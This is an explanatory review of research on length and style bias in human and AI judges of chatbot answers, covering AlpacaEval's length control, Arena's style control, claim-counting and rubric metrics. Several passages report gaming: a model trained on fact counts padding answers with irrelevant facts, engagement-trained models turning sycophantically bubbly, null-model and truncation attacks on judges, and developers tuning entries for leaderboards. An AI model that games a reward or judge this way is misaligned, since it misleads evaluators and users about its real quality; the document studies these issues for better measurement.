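*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested how closely approval follows correctness. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some had deliberate factual errors and some were in imperfect English, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The study used their choices to give each kind of answer an Elo rating, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

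| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowd's rating of it by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The experts and both models rated answers with major errors below the short correct ones. When the errors were minor, however, both models rated the long flawed answer above the short correct one, and the experts rated the two about equally.

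Part of the penalty for short answers may be fair. A correct 100-word answer can contain more than a correct 50-word one, and the model judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. The crowd's ratings may also reflect inattention more than taste, since their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became noticeably better at marking down factual errors, but the crowd did not.

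The models are long out of date, but newer data show similar preferences. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates from votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that making an answer one standard deviation longer wins it 60% of comparisons, while raising its accuracy from 7 to 10 out of 10 wins it 57%. Users in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) overwhelmingly preferred a confident wrong answer to an admission of not knowing.

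*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a language-model judge lowers its scores for different faults. The researchers took one model's responses to the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark and made several versions, each altering every response in the same way. In one version, GPT-4o-mini compressed the responses as far as it could, under instructions to keep the factual claims. In another, the researchers changed one important fact in each response by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never". The compressed responses lost 63% of the original score, the ones with the wrong fact lost 13%, and a sarcastic version lost 96%. Maximum compression may remove explanation that a reader would want, but a reader who acts on the wrong fact is probably worse off than one who gets a terse but accurate reply.

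The team also asked whether training that raises a model's score from such a judge improves anything else. To find out, they assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has 152,380 data points, and every question has a known right answer. The table shows how scores changed when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning on three datasets.

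| Fine-tuning data | Judge's score (Arena-Hard) | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose every time and world knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction following are smaller than their margins of error. In the Magpie case, the clearest gain on a ground-truth task was 5 points on safety, but a reader who looked only at the judge's score would think the model had improved greatly.

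Feuer and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Those two had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but the first two look weak rather than absent. Knowledge tests also don't measure whether a model has become clearer at explaining things it could already answer correctly, so some of what the judge preferred may have been real improvement.

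### Whether people can pick what helps them

Approval would be a reasonable stand-in for outcomes if readers could tell which answers would help them. Balepur and colleagues tested whether they can, using 126 people and 300 questions, half maths problems and half trivia questions that take several lookups. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question without revealing the answer. Participants first chose the plan they expected to help them more. They then worked through one of the two, picked at random, with a calculator or a search tool and a limit of 180 seconds. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 timed attempts.

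A plan might look helpful only because skilled people happened to get it. The team therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and items' difficulty together. In simplified form, for user $j$ with skill $\theta_j$ and a question-and-plan pair $i$ with difficulty $\beta_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\log t_{ij}] = \mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j)$$

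The parameter $\gamma_i$ sets how strongly skill matters for that item, $\mu$ is a baseline, and the time $t_{ij}$ counts only if the user got the answer right. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower $\beta$ let people answer more accurately and quickly, so it is more helpful. This is close to the outcome interpretation above, but it includes reading time in the total.

People preferred the more helpful plan 52.0% of the time in maths and 55.7% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o as a judge chose it 58.7% and 56.3% of the time. Six reward models ranged from 51.3% to 60.0% in maths and from 50.7% to 53.3% in trivia. Personal taste doesn't explain the gap between preference and helpfulness, because individuals generally did no better with the plan they had chosen than with the one they had rejected.

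These percentages probably understate how well people can judge. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the "more helpful" label is noisy, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it. When two plans were about equally good, judges had little difference to detect. But this noise doesn't explain why the reward models agreed with people's preferences more often than with people's results.

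Users preferred plans with fewer steps, the reverse of the usual length bias, while the models scored plans with more steps higher in trivia. Shorter plans did help people in trivia, but in maths neither the number of steps nor the length of their wording predicted success. A general bonus or penalty for length would therefore have been wrong for at least one of the two tasks. In one maths problem, every user chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a redundant instruction to round the result.

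Correctness didn't guarantee a good outcome either. Among 100 failed attempts by people and by a GPT-4o agent to follow the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. One question was about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. All users given a plan to find his "major films" reached the answer, but only 67% succeeded with a plan to find his "biggest box office hit", which led five people to the page for *John Carter*.

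### Longer explanations and the reader's judgement

A reader also needs to know when to distrust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people responses from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The responses varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest kind, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

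Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the 9-word statements, where 0.5 is guessing. The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. This comes close to showing directly that approval can rise without leaving the reader any better off. However, the participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and someone able to check the reasoning might have got more from it.

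In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a more recent model, GPT-5. Twenty-four professionals each judged 15 responses to critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct, and seven had a wrong conclusion planted after sound reasoning. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the team divided them into three groups by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

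| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Model was right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The study gives only weak evidence that medium length is best when the model is wrong. It had few participants, and its seven wrong responses were split across three length groups, leaving two or three in each. Each question appeared at only one length, so one unusually easy error could produce the whole pattern. Longer responses also took more time to read, and the study can't separate the effect of time from that of length. The evidence is stronger that people missed most of the planted errors in both the short and the long responses, so extra explanation doesn't protect readers who accept the conclusion anyway.

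### Tests on real users and simulated ones

The most direct test of length would give real users shorter or longer answers at random and record whether they finished what they were doing. No company seems to have published such a test. The A/B tests that companies do publish, which give different users different versions of a system, measure other things. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared three versions of a model on at least a million prompts each and counted how often users left a "Love" reaction. Training for that reaction made it more frequent, but also made the model's tone bubblier. The version trained most heavily for it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) judges updates by engagement and only monitors response length.

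*SkillChain* (2026) goes further and counts time spent on the response page as a benefit. By that measure, the padded git answer beats the short one because it keeps the user there for 7 more seconds, which the outcome formula subtracts. Users may stay longer because they are carefully reading something useful or because they are searching for the one line that matters. Researchers can't distinguish these cases unless they also record whether the user completed the task.

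Simulated users make task success much cheaper to measure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split the instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times. For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies into five groups of two. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, for the shortest, middle and longest groups.

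| Task | Shortest replies | Middle | Longest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Calls to software tools | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Captions for tables | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Longer replies were associated with worse results on every task except tool calls. Replies were sorted by length within each model and instruction, so weak models or hard tasks producing more text can't explain the pattern. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions about details the user hasn't yet given, and that these assumptions confuse the model later.

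But the study did not control reply length, so failure could have made the replies longer. In code and maths, models that attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored an average of 30.9, against 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. A premature attempt is longer than a clarifying question, so answering too early could cause both the long replies and the low score. Models also tended to build on their failed attempts, which made each new attempt longer than the last in most of the tasks. Conversations stopped once the model got a fully correct answer, so successful ones often ended before the attempts grew longer. Telling the models to reply briefly in a random half of the conversations would show whether length itself lowers scores.

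## Counting the information in an answer

If researchers could count the useful content of an answer directly, they would not need to correct its score for length, because padding would not add to the count. The hard part is deciding which content is useful.

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of 500 answers to mostly factual questions into six kinds by hand. About 42% of it was the minimal answer, 18% was irrelevant, 5% was conversational ("I hope that helps!") and roughly 2% was repetition. The remaining third consisted of explanations and additional helpful information, such as adding that Paris is a centre of art and culture after naming it as the capital of France. Such additions might interest a tourist but not someone doing a crossword, yet any way of counting content has to treat them as either information or verbosity.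 Today's proportions will differ, because the models are old and some of them kept producing text long after answering.

### Information as surprise

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

The first part, desirability, covers traits such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer and tends to grow with length. On this view, judges like long answers mostly because they contain more information.

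The team measures information mass by conditional entropy, which is how surprising the answer is, on average, to someone who already knows the prompt. A word to which a model assigns a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a word with probability 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. In practice the team uses von Neumann entropy, following earlier work on language models. It is higher for varied text than for repetitive text.

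To test the split, the researchers had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in several styles, then judge each version against its ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times in a row were three times as long but had the same entropy, and they won less than half of their comparisons. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with trivia and tangential anecdotes had about the same entropy as the ordinary answers and also won less than half. When the researchers instead varied how much the answers covered, concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%. Human judges showed the same pattern, with win rates of 10.8% and 61.6%.

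The researchers also asked for answers of five different lengths. The ordinary answers they competed against averaged 364 words, with an entropy of 0.569.

| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The tripled answers are decent evidence that GPT-4 did not reward length as such, but word-for-word repetition is easier to spot than ordinary padding. The result also depends on the judge, since the tripled answers had a significantly higher win rate when the much smaller Llama-3-8B judged them. The comparison of five lengths can't separate information from length, because both rise together. The team's test of ten reward models on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers has the same problem. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest.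 Hu and colleagues call this length bias, although by their own measure the detailed answers contain more information.

A more basic problem is that entropy measures how surprising or varied a text is, not how useful it is. It does handle stock phrases well, since "I hope this helps you out!" is so predictable that it carries very little information. But an anecdote about a developer's holiday could carry as many bits as the warning about `--hard`. The false claim that `git reset --hard HEAD` keeps your changes would probably carry more bits than the truth, because a model trained on accurate text about Git would assign the false claim a lower probability.

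In the two-part formula, desirability has to make up for all of this. Hu and colleagues define it as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, but they don't measure it separately. When the win rate fell at 913 words while entropy kept rising, they attributed the fall to lower desirability. That may be right, but without a separate measurement, desirability could be used to explain any result. Their split is a sensible description of what judges respond to, and it led them to build AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares answers of similar length, but the split doesn't provide a count of useful content.

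### Counting claims

Another approach is to count facts and check them. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe a typical system. A language model goes through an answer sentence by sentence and extracts each claim that someone could verify, skipping advice, opinion and fiction. The system then runs a Google search for each claim, and a language model decides whether up to ten results support it. If $S$ of the $N$ claims have support, the answer's precision is

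$$P = \frac{S}{N}$$

Precision alone favours short answers, since one safe fact scores 100%. Recall, the share of the wanted facts that the answer contains, would balance it, but nobody can list every fact that an ideal long answer should include. Wei and colleagues, who built an earlier fact-checking system called SAFE, proposed in 2024 to replace the list with a number $K$:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

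Recall rises with each true fact up to the $K$th and then stays constant. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a short answer contains 8 true facts and no false ones, and a long answer contains 20 true facts and 10 false ones.

| | Precision | F1@8 | F1@12 | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Long answer | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

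The two answers are the same in every column, but the short one scores higher when $K$ is 8, the long one scores higher when $K$ is 16, and they tie at 12. $K$ represents how much the reader wants. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains it as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. Someone who wants a quick orientation and someone preparing a lecture could therefore both be right to rank these answers differently.

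Evaluators rarely ask readers what $K$ should be. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of facts in the tested models' own answers to that kind of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same kind of median, has GPT-5 run the system, and calls the recall half of the score "helpfulness". Using a median of the models' own answers lets length bias back in. If all the other models in a comparison started giving 16 true facts instead of 8, the median would rise, and the score of a model that kept giving the same 8 would fall from 1.00 to 0.67.

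A claim counter scores the wrong git answer 0 at any $K$ because all its claims are false, and many judges would do worse. But the counter also gives credit for padding. One reasonable split finds two checkable claims in the short answer (the command removes the last commit, and it keeps the changes staged) and five in the answer with the warning. The padded answer has three true claims, because it adds that many developers need to undo a commit from time to time. At $K = 5$ the short answer scores 0.57, the padded one 0.75 and the one with the warning 1.00. At $K = 2$ all three score 1.00.

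How finely the system splits the text directly affects how reliable recall is, according to *LongRecall* (2025). Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a single remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The way a system splits an answer can therefore raise its fact count. Checking the claims is also uncertain. When people compared 320 extracted claims with the search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%. The rest were inconclusive, and VeriScore counts those as unsupported, so low precision can mean that the claims are obscure rather than false. Counting claims also works only for factual writing. GPT-4's stories had 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, compared with 2.24 in its answers to one set of factual prompts.

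Longer answers tend to be less accurate per fact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. They found that 94.5% of the facts were true at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. The main cause seems to be that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then draws on less reliable details. Early errors did not lead to more errors later; when the researchers put a false birth date in the first sentence, later sentences were as accurate as before. The decline is small. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the words, about 89.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words are true, so a reader who wants those facts is better off with the long biography.

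### When a model trains on the count

A count that works for comparing finished models can fail as a reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that training a policy only for factual precision made its answers much shorter and less detailed. Rewarding the number of facts caused a different problem. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

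Their eventual reward for an answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$ has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term of the reward is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second increases with detail, but each additional fact adds less. The third is a bonus given if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. After training on this reward, the policy's precision was on average 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, and it gave 23% more true facts. The judge still preferred its answers more than half the time.

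The weight $\lambda$ plays much the same role as $K$. Without the judge's bonus, the 20-fact answer from the earlier example scores higher than the 8-fact answer once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.29. Counting facts reduced the reliance on approval here but did not end it, because relevance now depends on a judge and any length bias that judge has.

A stricter count would include only relevant facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents about the question, extracts a set of reference facts from them, and measures how many of the salient ones an answer covers. General facts about immigration law would then not count in an answer about Leon Wildes unless the documents contained them. But the reference set can be incomplete, so a warning that no retrieved document mentions would not count either. This problem disappears only when the task specifies what the answer must contain. *Precise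 Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* includes a task in which the model must write a text containing every claim on a given list, so $K$ is the number of claims on that list.

### Length allowances in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval met this problem two decades earlier. In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included definition questions of the form "Who is X?" and "What is X?". Assessors listed the facts that a good answer could contain, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. Recall was the share of vital nuggets in the answer. For precision, the assessors could not list everything else that an answer contained, so they used its length. Each nugget in the answer earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. For an answer of $\ell$ characters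 with $n$ nuggets, precision was

$$P = \min\left(1,\, \frac{100\,n}{\ell}\right)$$

This penalises padding only once an answer exceeds the allowance, which was generous. The padded git answer has about 210 characters and two nuggets, so its precision would be about 0.95. The final score in 2003 also treated recall as five times as important as precision, so the padding would lower that score by only about 0.2%.

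Other retrieval measures reduce the value of information that comes late. The U-measure, which Tetsuya Sakai and Zhicheng Dou proposed in 2013, multiplies the value $g_i$ of each useful item by a factor that falls with the amount of text $n_i$ the reader must get through first:

$$U = \sum_i g_i \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{n_i}{L}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the amount of text after which the reader gives up. If $L$ is 100 words, the git command keeps 99% of its value in the short answer, where one word comes before it, and 77% in the padded answer, where 23 words come before it. The cheery line at the end of the padded answer doesn't reduce that value, which seems fair, since the reader already has what they need by then. Like $K$, $L$ describes the reader, and someone has to choose it.

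### Rubrics and the price of a character

Rubrics let an expert decide in advance which content matters for each question. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Negative scores are raised to 0.

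A rubric for the git question might give 10 points for a correct command, 5 for saying that the changes stay staged, 5 for warning about `--hard`, and −10 for recommending a command that destroys work. The short and padded answers would both score 75%, the answer with the warning 100%, and the wrong answer 0%. This ranks the answers better than any of the earlier counts did. The padded answer gets no points for its remark about other developers because no criterion covers it.

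But the original formula has no term for length, so a model that can't identify which criteria apply can try to cover all of them. Each extra topic might earn points, and loses them only if it meets a negative criterion. Judges can also reintroduce length bias. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes most rubric benchmarks as weighted sums of checklist items that a person or language model must judge, and warns that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on overall impressions.

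OpenAI's later *HealthBench Professional* (2026) does adjust for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company Naver, gives the formula for an answer with score $s$ and $\ell$ characters:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 2.94 points out of 100 for every additional 1,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult questions from the original HealthBench, it subtracts 7.84. The table shows scores before and after the adjustment, with the models' hidden reasoning switched off.

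| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 → 32.0 | 67.9 → 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 → 41.2 | 62.4 → 59.1 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 → 25.3 | 50.2 → 43.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 → 18.5 | 37.9 → 34.2 |

Adjusting for length drops KMed-31B from first place to third on HealthBench Hard and moves GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional. The Naver team trained KMed-31B from Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly with rewards from rubrics and with no explicit limit on length. Its lead over Gemma on HealthBench Hard shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. The adjustment implies that its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 2,600 for Gemma. Rubric rewards may not be the only cause, since KMed-31B also learned to imitate answers from a larger model. Some gains don't depend on length. When the team prompted four models to ask about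 missing information and check the user's premises, all four scored higher on HealthBench Professional both before and after the adjustment.

This adjustment resembles the earlier outcome formula, with rubric points as the benefit and the same deduction for every character. Even useful text must therefore gain more points than its length subtracts. In the git example, the padding and the warning each add about 165 characters, which would lose 1.3 points at the HealthBench Hard rate. The warning gains 25 points from its criterion and the padding gains none, so the adjustment ranks the answers correctly, with the short answer now slightly ahead of the padded one. The rate is harder to justify as a measure of what the reader's time is worth. HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' conversations, and their time is presumably worth more than the average user's, yet its deduction per character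 is less than half as large. The rates probably reflect how strongly scores rise with length on each benchmark.

### Length beyond a sufficient answer

For some questions, people agree on how much is enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 such prompts. Sixty are empty or unclear messages such as "help", for which the best reply is a short question. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as a capital city, and 118 ask for one line of code, including Git commands. For each prompt $i$, the team wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If that baseline has $B_i$ characters and the model's answer has $L_i$, then

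$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\, L_i - B_i)$$

The YapIndex takes the median YapScore in each of the three groups and averages the medians, so a few very long answers can't dominate. Across 76 models, the median excess length varied about tenfold. Models tended to write more than needed in reply to unclear messages, and to add explanations and formatting to one-line commands.

YapBench is the most direct of these measures of verbosity, but it doesn't measure helpfulness, and its team doesn't claim that it does. If the baseline for the git question is the bare command, the short answer has a YapScore of about 65. The padded answer and the one with the warning both score about 230, and the dangerous wrong answer scores about 210, which is slightly better than either. A developer who trained a model to lower its YapIndex would need another test to check that the commands were still right and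 the important warnings were still included.

The baselines work because the team rewrote or removed any prompt on which reviewers repeatedly disagreed about what was sufficient. That excludes queries that call for long answers, and probably many ordinary ones. Even the git question might have been excluded, since a careful reviewer could insist that a sufficient answer includes the warning.

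## Adjusting win rates statistically for length

For most requests, people don't agree on how long a sufficient answer should be, so YapBench's method of subtracting the excess length directly doesn't work. Instead, evaluators usually keep the judge's verdicts and use regression to turn them into a length-controlled win rate.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval, step by step

In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could climb AlpacaEval's public leaderboard by making their models write longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

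Their first step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The model term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ measures how strongly this model's wins depend on length. The tanh function makes each extra word count for less than the one before, and equals 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ measures how much that difficulty affects this model's results. The researchers estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all the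 models on the leaderboard, then fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

For example, suppose a model has a model term of 0.2, a length coefficient of 0.8, an instruction term of zero, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the total is 0.81 and the raw win rate is about 69%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the controlled win rate is about 55%. On this estimate, length accounts for about 14 of the 19 percentage points by which the raw win rate exceeds 50%.

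The 55% is a prediction, since nobody shortens the answers or shows them to the judge again. It still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 55% into 45%. Most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

### What changed on the leaderboard

The models that Dubois and colleagues tested in 2024 are long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They told each model either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate.

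| Model | Concise instruction | No extra instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

The baseline's swing shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's shrank only from 15 points to 12, although its scores were also higher after the correction. Asking Claude for detail still raised its controlled win rate by 5 points. The detailed answers may have been better, or the correction may have been incomplete; the table is consistent with both.

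Controlling for length also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with 2,049 for the baseline, rose 20 places. The biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. For example, the win rate of Snorkel's version of Mistral, trained with DPO and run with best-of-16 sampling, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues consider these falls consistent with developers having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

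### Style control in the arena

Arena shows a user two answers from anonymous models and turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to that model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The $\beta$ values are the models' ratings after the adjustment. Each $z_k$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. Three of the style features come from counts of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The fourth is the relative difference in length:

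$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

The arena measures the length gap between two answers as a fraction of their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. It fits one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each model.

Length had a far larger effect than any of the Markdown features. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

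Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* gives as the reason for adding extra features to the Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat answers. The entry implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases it had found in a new source of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

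### Llama 4 and the traits left out

A regression can adjust only for the traits included in it. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the arena differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version and tightened its rules.

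The same month, Arena extended style control to the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash rated from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, an advantage that correcting only for length and Markdown would not have removed.

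Adjusting for more traits does not solve the problem of selection either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately in the arena without disclosing it, and that scores were reported selectively. A developer who tests many private versions and publishes the best can benefit from anything voters like, including traits nobody has thought to measure.

### Gaming a controlled score

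Correcting for length gives short answers extra credit, which developers can also exploit. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this on their own metric by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They kept in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression is then fitted to data in which the model wins when its answers are as long as the baseline's and loses when they are short, which suggests that it would win almost everywhere if it wrote more. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

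To limit the attack's effect, the team penalises large values of $\phi$, so the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This brought the figure down to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate. The same attack had a much larger effect on a simpler method, raising its score by 40.8 points. That method averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter.

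In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same useless response to every instruction. The main failure was the judge's, since the raw win rate was already 76.9%, but the length correction raised it to 86.5% by rewarding the response for being short.

Inflating a win rate by writing longer answers is easier to prevent. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied the arena's style control to Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B various instructions about style.

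| Instruction | Raw score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Avoid Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

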